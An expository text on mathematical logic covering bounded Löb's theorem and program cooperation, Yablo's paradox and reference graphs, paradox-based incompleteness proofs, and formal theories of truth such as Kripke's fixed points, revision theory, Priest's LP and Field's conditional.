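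The unlimited search is the least realistic assumption. If there is no proof, the search never ends, so the program never defects. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) considers FairBots that check only proofs of at most k characters and defect if they find none. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do, and none gave the right answer with a valid argument. Most expected both programs to find no proof and defect. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that the programs cooperate once k is large enough. The steps of Löb's proof make the proofs longer, but they stay within the limit for large k because writing the number k takes only about log k characters.

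Critch also argues that a FairBot does not give up a point by cooperating with another FairBot, even when the two run in separate rooms and what one prints cannot influence the other. A program that defected would not be a FairBot, and its opponent would find no proof that it cooperates.

No one yet knows how large k must be. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem and refers to a "repaired" version of the argument for cooperation. Even a moderate k could make the search impractical, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length.

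Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used the proof assistant Lean to check results about programs with limited searches. Some outcomes depend on unanswered questions about the lengths of proofs, and the theorems state this dependence explicitly. They also solved the open problem of what happens when a FairBot with a limited search meets its mirror image. For unlimited searches, provability logic shows that FairBot cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent, and that its mirror image cooperates if and only if PA is consistent. Since PA is consistent, FairBot defects and gets 3 points, while its mirror image cooperates and gets none.

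Programs can also cooperate without proofs by simulating each other. If each program always simulated the other, neither would finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that avoid this by cooperating without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise copying what the simulated opponent does. With two players, the chain of simulations eventually ends. With three, a program that simulates both of the others starts an average of 2 − 2ε new simulations, each of which may start more, so for small ε their number can grow without limit.

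## Paradox and incompleteness without self-reference

Curry's paradox doesn't use the word "not", but its sentence still refers to itself. We can test whether self-reference causes the paradox by spreading the references over several sentences. The front of a postcard reads "The sentence on the back is true", and the back reads "The sentence on the front is false". If the front is true, so is the back, which makes the front false. If the front is false, the back is not true, so the front is not false. Neither sentence mentions itself. People often credit the postcard to Philip Jourdain, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that its inventor may have been G. G. Berry, an Oxford librarian, and that John Buridan had a puzzle with the same structure in the fourteenth century.

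Longer loops behave the same way. Suppose each sentence calls the next one true or false, and the last calls the first true or false. If "false" occurs an odd number of times, going once round the loop reverses the starting truth value, which is a contradiction. If it occurs an even number of times, there are two consistent assignments of truth values. For example, when two sentences call each other false, one is true and the other false, but nothing determines which.

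The postcard paradox is still circular, because its references lead back to where they began. In 1985 the American philosopher Stephen Yablo found a paradox whose references never return to their starting point.

### Yablo's paradox

Take an infinite list of sentences S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, in which each sentence says that all later ones are untrue:

*Sₙ: for every k > n, Sₖ is not true.*

1. Suppose that some Sₙ is true. Then no later sentence is true.
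2. So Sₙ₊₁ is not true, and neither is any sentence after it. But Sₙ₊₁ says only that the sentences after it are untrue. So Sₙ₊₁ is true, which is a contradiction.
3. This holds for every n, so no sentence on the list is true.
4. Then no sentence after S₀ is true. That is what S₀ says, so S₀ is true, which contradicts step 3.

The list has to be infinite. If it stopped at S₁₀₀, S₁₀₀ would be true because there would be no later sentences for it to deny, and all the others would be false. Each sentence must also refer to infinitely many others. If each one denied only the next hundred, we could make S₀ true, the next hundred false, S₁₀₁ true, and so on.

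Yablo's paradox matters for any attempt to avoid the liar by sorting sentences into levels, where each sentence can be about the truth of lower-level sentences only, because Yablo's list obeys this rule if the levels go down forever. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox*, Albert Visser independently answered a closely related question about languages that each contain a truth predicate for the language below.

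### Is the list circular?

Yablo holds that no sentence on the list refers to itself, even indirectly, because each is only about later ones. The philosopher Graham Priest objected in 1997 that the way we specify the list is circular. Nobody can check infinitely many sentences one by one, so step 3 has to reason about an arbitrary Sₙ. This requires a general description of the sentences, and the one above uses "S" to explain what "S" means. In arithmetic, a version of the diagonal lemma provides a formula Y(x) such that, for each n, Y(n) is provably equivalent to "for every k > n, Y(k) is not true". So Y is a fixed point, like the liar sentence.

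*Dangerous Reference Graphs and Semantic Paradoxes* (Rabern, Rabern and Macauley, 2013) summarises Roy Cook's reply. Cook grants that the version with "for every k" is circular in this sense, but points out that such circularity occurs everywhere in arithmetic, so it is a poor explanation for a paradox. Cook then removes the circularity by using infinitely long sentences. S₀ becomes "S₁ is not true, and S₂ is not true, and …", with no general predicate, and the contradiction remains.

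A defender of Priest could answer that we understand an infinitely long sentence only through a rule for continuing it, but some lists have no such rule. Hsiung's *Reference Digraphs of Non-Self-Referential Paradoxes* mentions a method by Butler that yields as many variants of Yablo's paradox as there are real numbers. A language has only as many predicates as there are natural numbers, so most of these variants have no specification, circular or not.

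Cook's version supports Yablo's claim about what the sentences refer to, because it keeps the contradiction without the circular predicate. Priest may still be right about how we come to recognise the paradox.

### Yablo's list in arithmetic

In arithmetic, step 3 turns out to need more than the other steps. Add a predicate True to the language of PA, along with the T-schema for each sentence on the list:

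*True(⌜Y(n)⌝) ↔ Y(n), for n = 0, 1, 2, …*

A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these instances, and any finite number of them are consistent. Suppose the last one used is for Y(100). We can let True apply to Y(100) and nothing else. Then Y(100) holds, because no later sentence counts as true, and Y(0) to Y(99) fail, because Y(100) comes after them and counts as true. All 101 instances are then correct. The same method works whichever instance is last, so the theory with the full list of instances is consistent.

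But it is ω-inconsistent. Steps 1 and 2 work for each particular n, so the theory proves ¬Y(0), ¬Y(1), ¬Y(2) and so on. By the T-schema, it also proves of each particular sentence on the list that it is not true. Yet ¬Y(0) means that some later sentence is true, so the theory also proves that the list contains a true sentence.

The theory cannot combine its infinitely many separate proofs into the general statement of step 3. It can do so if we replace the separate instances with a stronger, single axiom that the equivalence holds for all x. The theory can then carry out steps 1 and 2 once, for a variable n, and prove that no sentence on the list is true, from which the contradiction follows. The liar paradox, by contrast, needs only one instance of the T-schema.

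A similar list with provability in place of truth gives unprovable sentences. Let Z(n) state that T proves no Z(k) with k > n. Z(n) implies Z(n + 1), which makes the same claim about all but one of those sentences. So if T proved Z(n), it would prove Z(n + 1) and that Z(n + 1) has a proof, which contradicts Z(n). A consistent T therefore proves none of the sentences, so they are all true. T can formalise this argument, so each Z(n) is equivalent to Con(T), just as Gödel's sentence is.

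### Reference graphs

We can draw the references as a graph, with a dot for each sentence and an arrow from it to every sentence it refers to. The liar is a single dot with an arrow back to itself. The postcard has two dots with an arrow each way, and Yablo's list is an endless row of dots with an arrow from each dot to every later one.

The truth-teller has the same graph as the liar, so the graph alone does not determine whether a sentence is paradoxical. Beringer and Schindler (2017) distinguish the two in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of the Semantic Paradoxes* by marking the liar's arrow with a minus and the truth-teller's with a plus. But adding signs does not always settle whether a sentence is paradoxical. In one of their examples, C₁ is "C₁ is false or C₂ is true", and C₂ is "1 + 1 = 3". Since C₂ is false, C₁ amounts to the liar. If C₂ were "1 + 1 = 2", the arrows and signs would be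 the same, but C₁ would be true rather than paradoxical.

A graph can still show whether its pattern of reference makes a paradox possible. Rabern and colleagues call a graph dangerous if some set of sentences with that pattern cannot all be given consistent truth values. The single loop is dangerous because the liar has that pattern, even though the truth-teller, which is not paradoxical, has it too.

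A finite graph is dangerous if and only if it contains a cycle. Without a cycle, some sentences refer to no others. We can assign truth values to these first, then to the sentences that refer only to them, and so on. If there is a cycle, we can put a liar loop on it and keep all other references from affecting the truth values, for example by adding "and S₅ is either true or not true".

Rabern and colleagues proved that a dangerous graph without cycles must contain infinitely many sentences that each refer to infinitely many others. Hsiung extended this to arithmetic with a truth predicate, and showed that infinitely many such sentences must lie on a single infinite chain of references. These conditions are not sufficient. An infinite tree in which every sentence refers to infinitely many new ones meets them, but Beringer and Schindler proved that trees are harmless. Only one route leads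 to each sentence in a tree, whereas in Yablo's graph S₀ reaches S₂ both directly and through S₁, so two constraints apply to S₂ at once. A graph without cycles needs infinitely many such double routes to be dangerous.

### Are there only two patterns?

Beringer and Schindler conjectured that a graph is dangerous if and only if it contains a cycle or a version of Yablo's graph, possibly after shrinking finite connected groups of sentences to single dots. If so, every paradox of this kind has either a liar-like or a Yablo-like pattern of reference. *Reference patterns of semantic paradoxes and the problem of their graph-theoretic characterization* (Beringer, 2025) proves that each pattern is sufficient for danger. The proof that at least one of them is necessary requires additional assumptions, so the conjecture remains open.

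A related conjecture by Michał Walicki concerns sentences that each say only that everything they point to is false. Their truth values are consistent exactly when the true sentences form a *kernel*, a set of dots with no arrows between them such that every dot outside the set has an arrow into the set. An odd cycle has no kernel, and an even cycle has two. Richardson proved in 1953 that a graph with no odd cycles has a kernel if each dot has only finitely many outgoing arrows. *Sometime a Paradox, Now Proof* (2019) shows that no formula of first-order logic, the logic of PA, can express that a graph has a kernel, essentially because ruling out cycles of lengths 1, 3, 5 and so on takes infinitely many formulas.

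Walicki conjectured that a graph without odd cycles has a kernel, as does every part of it, unless it contains a certain Yablo-like pattern. This pattern is an endless chain on which infinitely many sentences each have infinitely many separate routes to the chain. Walicki proved the conjecture in 2019 for graphs with finitely many "ends", which are roughly the different directions in which endless chains can go. In *Parity-safe digraphs with countably many ends are kernel-perfect* (2026), Dyrkolbotn, Claude Fable 5.2 and Walicki extended the proof to graphs whose ends can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and checked the new proof in Lean. The conjecture is still open for graphs with uncountably many ends.

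They also found that Walicki's condition rules out more than necessary. Suppose each sentence on Yablo's list denies only the sentences an odd number of places later. The separate routes remain, but we can consistently make the even-numbered sentences true and the odd-numbered ones false. For sentences that only deny, a paradox needs separate routes, one with an odd number of steps and one with an even number, and the 2026 theorem takes this into account.

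The same arrows can produce a paradox if some sentences affirm others instead of denying them. Suppose each odd-numbered sentence says that the next sentence is true, and each even-numbered sentence says that all later odd-numbered sentences are untrue. Each even-numbered sentence then in effect denies all later even-numbered ones, which recreates Yablo's paradox. A theorem about denials therefore does not automatically settle the conjecture about dangerous graphs, and Beringer's thesis treats the two as separate problems.

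In *Further Comments on Yablo's Construction*, Schlechta (2025) argues that every paradox of Yablo's general kind contains Yablo's graph. The argument uses a weakened logic, in which sentences are relevant to each other only if arrows connect them, and allows only one kind of local contradiction, a triangle of denials. So it does not settle the conjecture for classical logic either.

### Boolos's proof from Berry's paradox

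Some proofs of Gödel's theorem also do without a sentence that refers to itself. The American logician George Boolos published one in 1989, based on a paradox by G. G. Berry. In the paradox, the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words" seems to define that integer, yet it has only ten words.

The proof replaces definability in English with a notion that arithmetic can express. A formula *names* the number n if T proves that n is the only number satisfying it. Only finitely many formulas have fewer than k symbols, so they name only finitely many numbers. Let B(x) be the formula "x is the smallest number that no formula with fewer than k symbols names".

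The proof needs a k larger than the length of B, although B contains k. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) first counts the symbols in B with k left as a variable. If there are ℓ symbols, it sets k to 5ℓ, written in the formula as the product 5 × ℓ. The numeral for ℓ adds about ℓ symbols, so the finished formula has little more than 2ℓ symbols, well below 5ℓ.

Let b be the number that satisfies B, and suppose a consistent T proves B(b). T can also prove that no other number satisfies B, so B names b. But B has fewer than k symbols, and no formula with so few symbols names b. So T does not prove B(b), although B(b) is true.

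Boolos wrote that this proof "does not involve diagonalization" and gives "a different sort of reason" for incompleteness (quoted by Serény in *Boolos-style proofs of limitative theorems*). We never put a formula's code into the formula itself, and we need no diagonal to find a number missing from a finite list. However, self-application still enters through the choice of k instead of the diagonal lemma, because B is about all formulas with fewer than k symbols and is itself one of them. The proof also gives us less than Gödel's, which tells us how to write down G for any suitable theory. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* shows that no algorithm can find b for every such theory.

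### Chaitin's proof from program length

In 1971 Gregory Chaitin replaced the length of a definition with the length of a program. Let K(x) be the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs x. Chaitin's theorem is that, for any consistent theory T whose axioms a program can recognise, there is a number L such that T never proves "K(x) > L" for any particular x. Kritchman and Raz explain the argument in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2010).

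A program can search the proofs of T for a proof of some statement of the form "K(x) > L" and output the x from the first one it finds. Suppose L is 20,000 and the program takes 10,000 bits plus about 15 bits to write L. If the search succeeds, the program outputs x, so K(x) is at most about 10,015, which is less than L. This calculation can be carried out in T, so T proves both K(x) > L and its negation. A consistent T therefore proves no such statement. Yet K(x) > L is true for all but finitely many x, because only finitely many programs have at most L bits.

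*Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) points out that Berry's phrase describes the smallest number of its kind, whereas this program outputs the first one it finds in a proof. The program needs only a number L that exceeds its length, not its own text. Such an L is easy to find because writing L takes only about log L bits. But "K(x) > L" is a claim about all programs with at most L bits, including the search program. If the search program found a proof of the claim, it would output x and make the claim false, so the reversal we saw in the halting argument is still there.

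Chaitin telephoned Gödel about this proof in early 1974. In *The Berry Paradox*, Chaitin recalls that Gödel replied, "It doesn't matter which paradox you use." Gödel was right as far as proving that unprovable truths exist, but Chaitin was interested in what the new proof suggested about information and the limits of mathematics.

### The surprise examination

Kritchman and Raz note that the second incompleteness theorem follows directly from Gödel's proof of the first, but not from the proofs by Boolos and Chaitin, which give no explicit unprovable sentence. They derive the second theorem from Chaitin's theorem with an argument modelled on the surprise examination paradox. In this paradox, a teacher announces that there will be an exam next week, on a day the students will not know until it comes. The students reason that it cannot be on Friday, because they would know by Thursday evening.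 With Friday excluded, the same reasoning excludes Thursday, and then every other day.

The proof counts the numbers that no short program outputs, and rules out one possible count after another.

1. Choose L as in Chaitin's theorem. There are at most 2ᴸ⁺¹ programs with up to L bits, so they cannot output all of the 2ᴸ⁺¹ + 1 numbers from 0 to 2ᴸ⁺¹. Let m be how many of these numbers have K(x) > L. T proves that m is at least 1.
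2. Suppose m = 1. Then T can prove K(x) ≤ L for every number in the range except one, by running the short programs. Since T also proves that m is at least 1, it can conclude that K(x) > L for the remaining number. By Chaitin's theorem, a consistent T cannot do this. So if T is consistent, m is at least 2.
3. T can carry out this reasoning itself. If T proved Con(T), it would therefore prove that m is at least 2.
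4. Now suppose m = 2. T can deal with all but two of the numbers by running programs, and can then conclude that K(x) > L for both of the others. This is again impossible, so T proves that m is at least 3. Continuing in this way, T eventually proves that m is greater than the number of numbers in the range, which is a contradiction. So a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

In *Elements*, Nelson (2015) called Kritchman and Raz's proof "a stunning proof without self-reference or diagonalization". It does not use the diagonal lemma, but step 2 depends on Chaitin's theorem, and so on a program that would refute the claim it finds. It also needs the formula Prov and the same three derivability conditions as the usual proof, because statements about T's proofs still have to be proved in T.

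Kritchman and Raz then use the second incompleteness theorem to explain the students' mistake. They count the students as knowing the day if the students can prove it from the announcement and cannot prove any other day. If there has been no exam by Thursday evening, the students can prove that it will be on Friday. But this counts as knowledge only if the announcement is consistent with the rest of their mathematics, since otherwise they could prove every other day as well. The students cannot prove this consistency. They can exclude Friday only by assuming it, so the argument cannot be repeated for Thursday. This analysis uses a self-referential sentence, because the announcement is about what the students can prove from the announcement itself, and Kritchman and Raz construct it by Gödel's method.

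## Languages that contain their own truth predicate

In arithmetic, the liar argument shows only that no formula means "true". But English speakers apply the word "true" to English sentences, so logicians have looked for a consistent formal language with a truth predicate for its own sentences. Their proposals differ in what they give up to avoid the contradiction from the liar sentence L.

| Proposal | What it gives up | Status of L |
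|---|---|---|
| Tarski's levels | one word "true" for all sentences | cannot arise |
| Kripke's fixed points | a truth value for every sentence | undefined |
| Revision theory | a settled set of true sentences | alternates |
| Priest's logic | the rule that a contradiction implies everything | both true and false |
| Field's conditional | excluded middle and conditional proof | not determinately true |
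| Restricted logics | reusing premises or chaining arguments | varies |
| The theories KF and FS | some instances of the T-schema | varies |

Each proposal also faces a new paradox built from its own account of L. A proposal that calls L undefined, for example, has to deal with the sentence "This sentence is false or undefined". If that sentence is true, it is false or undefined, and if it is false or undefined, it is true. Philosophers call such a sentence a strengthened liar, and the general problem "revenge".

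### Tarski's levels

Tarski's solution for scientific languages was to divide "true" into many words. Level 0 contains sentences that do not mention truth. Level 1 adds "true₀", which applies only to sentences of level 0. Level 2 adds "true₁" for the sentences of level 1, and so on. Logic stays classical, and each of these words satisfies the T-schema for the sentences it applies to. "This sentence is not true₀" belongs to level 1, so it is not true₀. It is therefore true₁, and there is no contradiction.

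Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, used the Watergate scandal to show that Tarski's hierarchy rules out some ordinary assertions. Suppose Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, while Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Jones's "false" must then have a higher level than anything Nixon says about Watergate, and Nixon's "true" must have a higher level than anything Jones says about it. These requirements contradict each other, so at least one of the two men fails to say what he means.

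Yet we can often tell whether such statements are true. Suppose Jones says nothing else about Watergate, and eight of Nixon's ten other assertions about it are false. Then Jones is right however we classify Nixon's remark about him, which makes that remark true.

Jones's claim that most of Nixon's assertions are false and Nixon's remark that Jones is right are paradoxical if exactly five of Nixon's other ten assertions are false. If Jones is right, Nixon's remark is true, so only five of Nixon's eleven assertions are false and Jones is wrong. If Jones is wrong, the remark is false, so six are false and Jones is right. Kripke concluded that we cannot identify paradoxical sentences from their words or grammar alone, because ordinary statements about truth can become paradoxical if the facts are unfavourable.

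The strengthened liar for Tarski's levels is "This sentence is not true at any level". Defenders of the levels have to deny that anyone can form the predicate "true at some level". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the need to explain this restriction as a problem for all hierarchical views.

Contextualists, such as Charles Parsons and Tyler Burge, hold that the change of level happens within ordinary speech. We first conclude that L is not true, and then notice that this is what L says, so L seems to be true. On their view both conclusions are correct, because the context shifts between them and "true" applies to more in the later context. This explains reasoning that other theories have to treat as a mistake. But "This sentence is not true in any context" raises the same problem, and contextualists usually reply that nobody can speak about absolutely all contexts at once.

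### Keeping the harmless instances

It might seem simpler to keep one word "true" and drop only the instances of the T-schema that lead to contradictions. The American philosopher Vann McGee showed in 1992 why this does not work. For any sentence φ of arithmetic, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence γ such that PA proves

*γ ↔ (True(⌜γ⌝) ↔ φ).*

By classical logic, we can regroup this as (True(⌜γ⌝) ↔ γ) ↔ φ, so the instance of the T-schema for γ is equivalent to φ. If φ is Con(PA), accepting the instance amounts to accepting that PA is consistent. The instance we get from ¬Con(PA) amounts to accepting that PA is inconsistent. Each instance is consistent with PA, but we cannot accept both.

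McGee proved that there are uncountably many ways to keep as many instances as consistency allows, and that no program can list the instances kept in any of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth*, many consistent sets of instances prove false statements of arithmetic. We therefore need a reason to keep an instance beyond the fact that it causes no contradiction.

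### Kripke's construction

Kripke proposed keeping a single word "true" for all sentences but letting it be undefined for some. *Kripke on Truth* calls his paper the most influential publication on truth and paradox since Tarski's treatise.

We first need rules for sentences with undefined parts. Kripke used Kleene's "strong" tables, in which a compound sentence has a truth value whenever its defined parts determine one. A dash means "undefined", and the order of p and q does not matter.

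| p | q | p and q | p or q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | – | – | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| – | – | – | – |
| – | false | false | – |
| false | false | false | false |

"Not" exchanges true and false and leaves "undefined" unchanged. "Every" works like a long "and", and "some" like a long "or".

At stage 0, "true" is undefined for every sentence. We evaluate all the sentences we can, which includes all those that do not mention truth. At stage 1, "true" applies to the sentences that were true at stage 0, fails to apply to those that were false, and remains undefined for the rest. We then evaluate everything again, and continue in the same way. Here are five examples:

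| | stage 0 | stage 1 | stage 2 | later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: "Snow is white" | true | true | true | true |
| P: "S is not true" | – | false | false | false |
| Q: "P is not true, or L is true" | – | – | true | true |
| K: "K is true" (the truth-teller) | – | – | – | – |
| L: "L is not true" | – | – | – | – |

Q becomes true even though half of it never gets a value. We can't evaluate K or L at any stage because each needs its own value from the previous stage, and it never has one.

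The method works because a sentence that has a value keeps it when "true" gains new values. This follows from the tables, where replacing a dash in the first two columns with "true" or "false" never changes a result that was already true or false. The same property, monotonicity, let us build the factorial in stages. It depends on "not" leaving "undefined" unchanged. If "not" turned "undefined" into "true", L would be true at stage 0 and false at stage 1.

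Some sentences get a value only after all the finite stages. An example is the statement that S is true, that "S is true" is true, and so on without end. Each part gets its value at a later stage than the one before, so no finite stage gives a value to every part. After the finite stages, we combine all the values found so far and continue. The process must end because every stage before the last gives a value to at least one new sentence, and the sentences form a set, so they eventually run out.

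At the end, "true" applies to exactly the true sentences and fails to apply to exactly the false ones, so φ and "φ is true" always have the same status. This is a fixed point, because another round of evaluation changes nothing. It is also the least fixed point, so any sentence that has a value here has the same value in every other one.

In Kripke's theory, Jones and Nixon don't have to assign levels to their statements. If eight of Nixon's ten other assertions are false, Jones's statement becomes true at stage 1 and Nixon's at stage 2. If five are false, both statements stay undefined. A sentence that gets a truth value still has a level, which is the stage at which it first gets that value, but the facts determine the level and speakers need not know it.

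### Grounded and paradoxical sentences

Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a value in the least fixed point. K and L are both ungrounded, but they differ in other fixed points. If we begin by stipulating that K is true, it comes out true at every stage, and the process ends in a fixed point where K is true. If we stipulate that K is false, the process ends in a fixed point where K is false. Whichever value we stipulate for L, the next evaluation reverses it. Kripke defines a paradoxical sentence as one that, like L, has no value in any fixed point.

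A third example is the sentence "Either this sentence or its negation is true". It is ungrounded, but some fixed points make it true and none makes it false, because if it were false, its negation would be true, and so the sentence would be true. The construction exactly defines distinctions that philosophers had drawn by intuition.

### What the fixed point leaves out

Since L is undefined, "L or not L" is undefined too. So is "if L is true, then L is true", if we read "if p, then q" as "not p, or q". "Every true sentence is true" is also undefined, because one of its instances is about L. We can always infer "φ is true" from φ, and φ from "φ is true", but we cannot assert the T-schema for L. *Field's Logic of Truth* quotes a well-known complaint that with so few principles "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning can be carried on".

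Kripke suggested a remedy using Bas van Fraassen's method of supervaluations. At each stage, a sentence counts as true if it is true by classical logic however we fill the gaps in "true". "L or not L" is then true at once, while L remains undefined, since filling its gap with "true" makes it false and filling it with "false" makes it true. However, an "or" sentence can now be true when neither part is. We may also want to allow only consistent ways of filling the gaps. *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (2025) notes that monotonicity is then not enough to give a useful fixed point. There must also be at least one allowed way to fill the gaps at every stage, since otherwise every sentence would count as true for lack of a counterexample.

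The strengthened liar, "This sentence is false or undefined", is harder for Kripke's theory to handle. It would produce a contradiction if a language of this kind had a word that meant "undefined" and applied correctly to all the language's sentences, so no such language can contain one. Such a word would also break monotonicity, because "S is undefined" could be true at one stage and false at the next. We cannot even say truly in the language that L is not true, because that sentence is L itself.

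Kripke accepted this. In his view, "grounded", "paradoxical" and the sense in which L is not true all belong to a richer language that we use to describe the construction. He remarked that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remained. He defended the theory by arguing that ordinary speakers lack these notions until they reflect on paradoxes. This is plausible for everyday conversation, but it means the theory does not describe the English of philosophers who do reflect on paradoxes.

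Wintein's *On Languages That Contain Their Own Ungroundedness Predicate* (2011) gives conditions under which a language can contain a word for "ungrounded" that applies to its own sentences. Any such conditions must exclude the strengthened liar, so they limit which sentences can refer to themselves.

### Revision theory

Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger independently proposed another way to evaluate sentences in stages, and Gupta and Nuel Belnap developed it in a 1993 book. We begin with any guess about which sentences are true, evaluate every sentence by classical logic using that guess, and take the result as the next guess. Every sentence is therefore either true or false at each stage, with no gaps.

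| | stage 0 | stage 1 | stage 2 | stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, if we guess that nothing is true | true | false | true | false |
| K, if we guess that nothing is true | false | false | false | false |
| K, if we guess that everything is true | true | true | true | true |

Grounded sentences settle on the same value whatever we guess first. The truth-teller keeps the value we guessed, and the liar's value never settles. The theory therefore separates the three cases, as Kripke's does. Classical logic holds at every stage, so "Every true sentence is true" is always true.

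Gupta and Belnap treat each instance of the T-schema as a partial definition of "true". The definition is circular, because the instance for L uses "true" to explain when L is true. They conclude that truth is a circular concept, whose definition provides a rule for improving guesses about which sentences are true, not a fixed set of true sentences. One problem is that the T-schema for L is false at every stage if we read it as an ordinary equivalence, since L and "L is true" always have opposite values. In *Conditionals in Theories of Truth*, Gupta and Standefer respond by adding new conditionals to the language, arguing that the step from φ to "φ is true" and the step back need conditionals with different logics. Another problem is that the stages must continue beyond all the finite ones, and advocates disagree about how to treat sentences that have not settled by then.

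The strengthened liar is now "This sentence is not stably true". If it is stably true, then it is not stably true. If it is not stably true, then it is true at every stage, and so stably true. Gupta and Belnap reply that stability is a notion of their theory, not of the language it describes. They aimed to explain how "true" works, and they do not think this requires a language that can express everything about its own meaning. Their reply resembles Kripke's and leaves open the same question about the language in which they state it.

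### Sentences that are both true and false

The philosopher Graham Priest accepts the liar argument up to the contradiction and concludes that L is both true and not true. He rejects the last step, which infers every sentence from a contradiction. The logic he uses is called LP, for "logic of paradox". In *Notes to Liar Paradox*, Beall, Glanzberg and colleagues (2026) credit the logic to F. G. Asenjo, who published it in 1966, and the name to Priest.

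We get LP from Kleene's tables by reading the dash as "both true and false" and counting such sentences as true. L and "not L" then both hold, but "1 = 0" is only false, so it does not follow from them. Excluded middle holds for every sentence, and Kripke's method again gives a language in which φ and "φ is true" have the same value.

In Priest's approach, modus ponens fails if "if p, then q" means "not p, or q". Let p be L and q be "1 = 0". Because L is both true and false, p and "not p, or q" both hold, but q does not. Priest therefore needs another conditional, for which modus ponens is valid. But a Curry sentence made with this conditional cannot be both true and false, because if it is true, its absurd consequence follows. The solution for the liar therefore does not work for Curry's paradox, which also requires restricting the rules for "if".

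There is less difference between "both" and "neither" than the words suggest. Suppose someone claims that L is neither true nor false, so that neither L nor its negation is true. In a language where φ and "φ is true" are interchangeable, even after "not", we can rewrite each half of the claim:

- "L is not true" becomes "not L", and then "the negation of L is true".
- "The negation of L is not true" becomes "not not L", and then "L is true".

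The claim is therefore equivalent to "L and its negation are both true". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, defenders of gaps should not assert either claim, while defenders of LP can assert both.

LP can therefore state its own account of L, which Kripke's theory cannot. But it has difficulty saying that an ordinary sentence, such as "Snow is white", is true and not also false. We would like a phrase "just true" that excludes being false. If the phrase always did so, "This sentence is not just true" could not be true, false or both. A defender of LP can reply that sentences about being just true may be contradictory too, but then calling a sentence just true does not rule out that it is also false. Priest answers that we rule out a sentence by rejecting it, which is a different act from asserting its negation. This covers disagreement in conversation, but it does not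 help when "just true" is part of a longer sentence, such as "If the witness's statement is just true, the defendant is innocent".

### Field's conditional

The American philosopher Hartry Field keeps Kripke's gaps and adds a stronger "if", aiming for a language in which one can assert the T-schema for every sentence, including L.

Field's 2008 theory combines Kripke's construction with a form of revision. It uses the values 1 for true, ½ for undefined and 0 for false. We begin by giving every sentence of the form "if A, then B" the value ½ and run Kripke's construction. Then we revise each of these conditionals to 1 if B's value was at least as high as A's, and to 0 otherwise. We keep alternating between the construction and the revision through the transfinite ordinals. A sentence is true if its value settles on 1, false if it settles on 0, and undefined otherwise.

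"If φ, then φ" always gets 1 after the first round. Since φ and "φ is true" have equal values, both halves of the T-schema also get 1. The Curry sentence C, "If C is true, then 1 = 0", starts at ½. This is greater than 0, the value of "1 = 0", so C's next value is 0. Since 0 is not greater than 0, the value after that is 1, and C keeps alternating between 0 and 1. Because it never settles, C is undefined and does not prove that 1 = 0.

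But "if C, then, if C, then 1 = 0" is true because it follows directly from the T-schema, while "if C, then 1 = 0" is C itself, which is undefined. So we cannot infer the second from the first, and conditional proof is not always valid. Both this inference and conditional proof are still valid where excluded middle holds, which includes ordinary mathematics.

Field can also say that L is not determinately true, which Kripke could not. Here "determinately A" means "A, and it is not the case that if A, then not A". Since L and "not L" both have the value ½, "if L, then not L" is true, so L is not determinately true. The strengthened liar is then "This sentence is not determinately true". Field's theory does not imply that this sentence is not determinately true, only that it is not determinately determinately true. The next liar, "This sentence is not determinately determinately true", needs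 three uses of "determinately", and the sequence continues into the transfinite.

No single operator means "determinately" at all these levels, and Field argues that there is no coherent notion for such an operator to express. So the language has one word for truth but an endless series of words for determinate truth. This still leaves a hierarchy, but it is an improvement on Tarski's because speakers use "true" far more often than "determinately true".

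In *On artifacts and truth-preservation*, Standefer criticises which arguments Field's theory counts as valid and how it treats the claim that valid arguments preserve truth. Standefer finds that one way to repair the second problem makes the first worse. Field was also not convinced that the new conditional was the ordinary "if", and wrote in *Precis of saving truth from paradox* (2010) that we first need a good theory of how that word behaves when no paradox is involved. In the later *Indicative Conditionals, Restricted Quantification, and Naive Truth*, Field extended Kripke's theory to a conditional that philosophers use for ordinary English "if", and combined it with a separate conditional for sentences such as "All As are Bs". Field published a further paper in the series in 2026.

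### Limits on reusing and chaining premises

Some logicians keep the T-schema and the usual rules for "not" and "if", and instead change the rules for combining steps into an argument.

Some logicians reject contraction, the rule that lets an argument use the same assumption more than once. The liar argument uses the supposition that L is true twice, once to derive that L is not true and once to contradict this. If each supposition can be used only once, the argument cannot combine these two steps. The same restriction blocks Curry's argument. However, we then have to count how often an argument uses each premise, which mathematicians do not normally do. We also need two versions of "and", one that lets us use either part but not both, and one that lets us use both.

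A revenge paradox arises if the language has a phrase that allows unlimited reuse. Suppose "reusably A" means that we may use A as often as we like in a proof, and consider "If this sentence is reusably true, then 1 = 0". Curry's argument works again for this sentence, so defenders of this approach have to keep such a phrase out of the language or weaken its rules.

Another group gives up chaining, which logicians call cut. This is the rule that lets us use the conclusion of one argument as a premise of the next. In strict-tolerant logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion is never false when its premises are fully true. We use Kripke's values, so L has the value ½. Consider three arguments:

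1. "1 = 1, so L" is valid, because L is never false.
2. "L, so 1 = 0" is valid, because L is never fully true.
3. "1 = 1, so 1 = 0" is invalid.

Chaining the first two would give the third. Every classically valid argument remains valid, and adding the T-schema doesn't let us prove everything. *Sequent calculi for first-order ST* (2026) develops formal proof systems for the version of this logic with "every" and "some".

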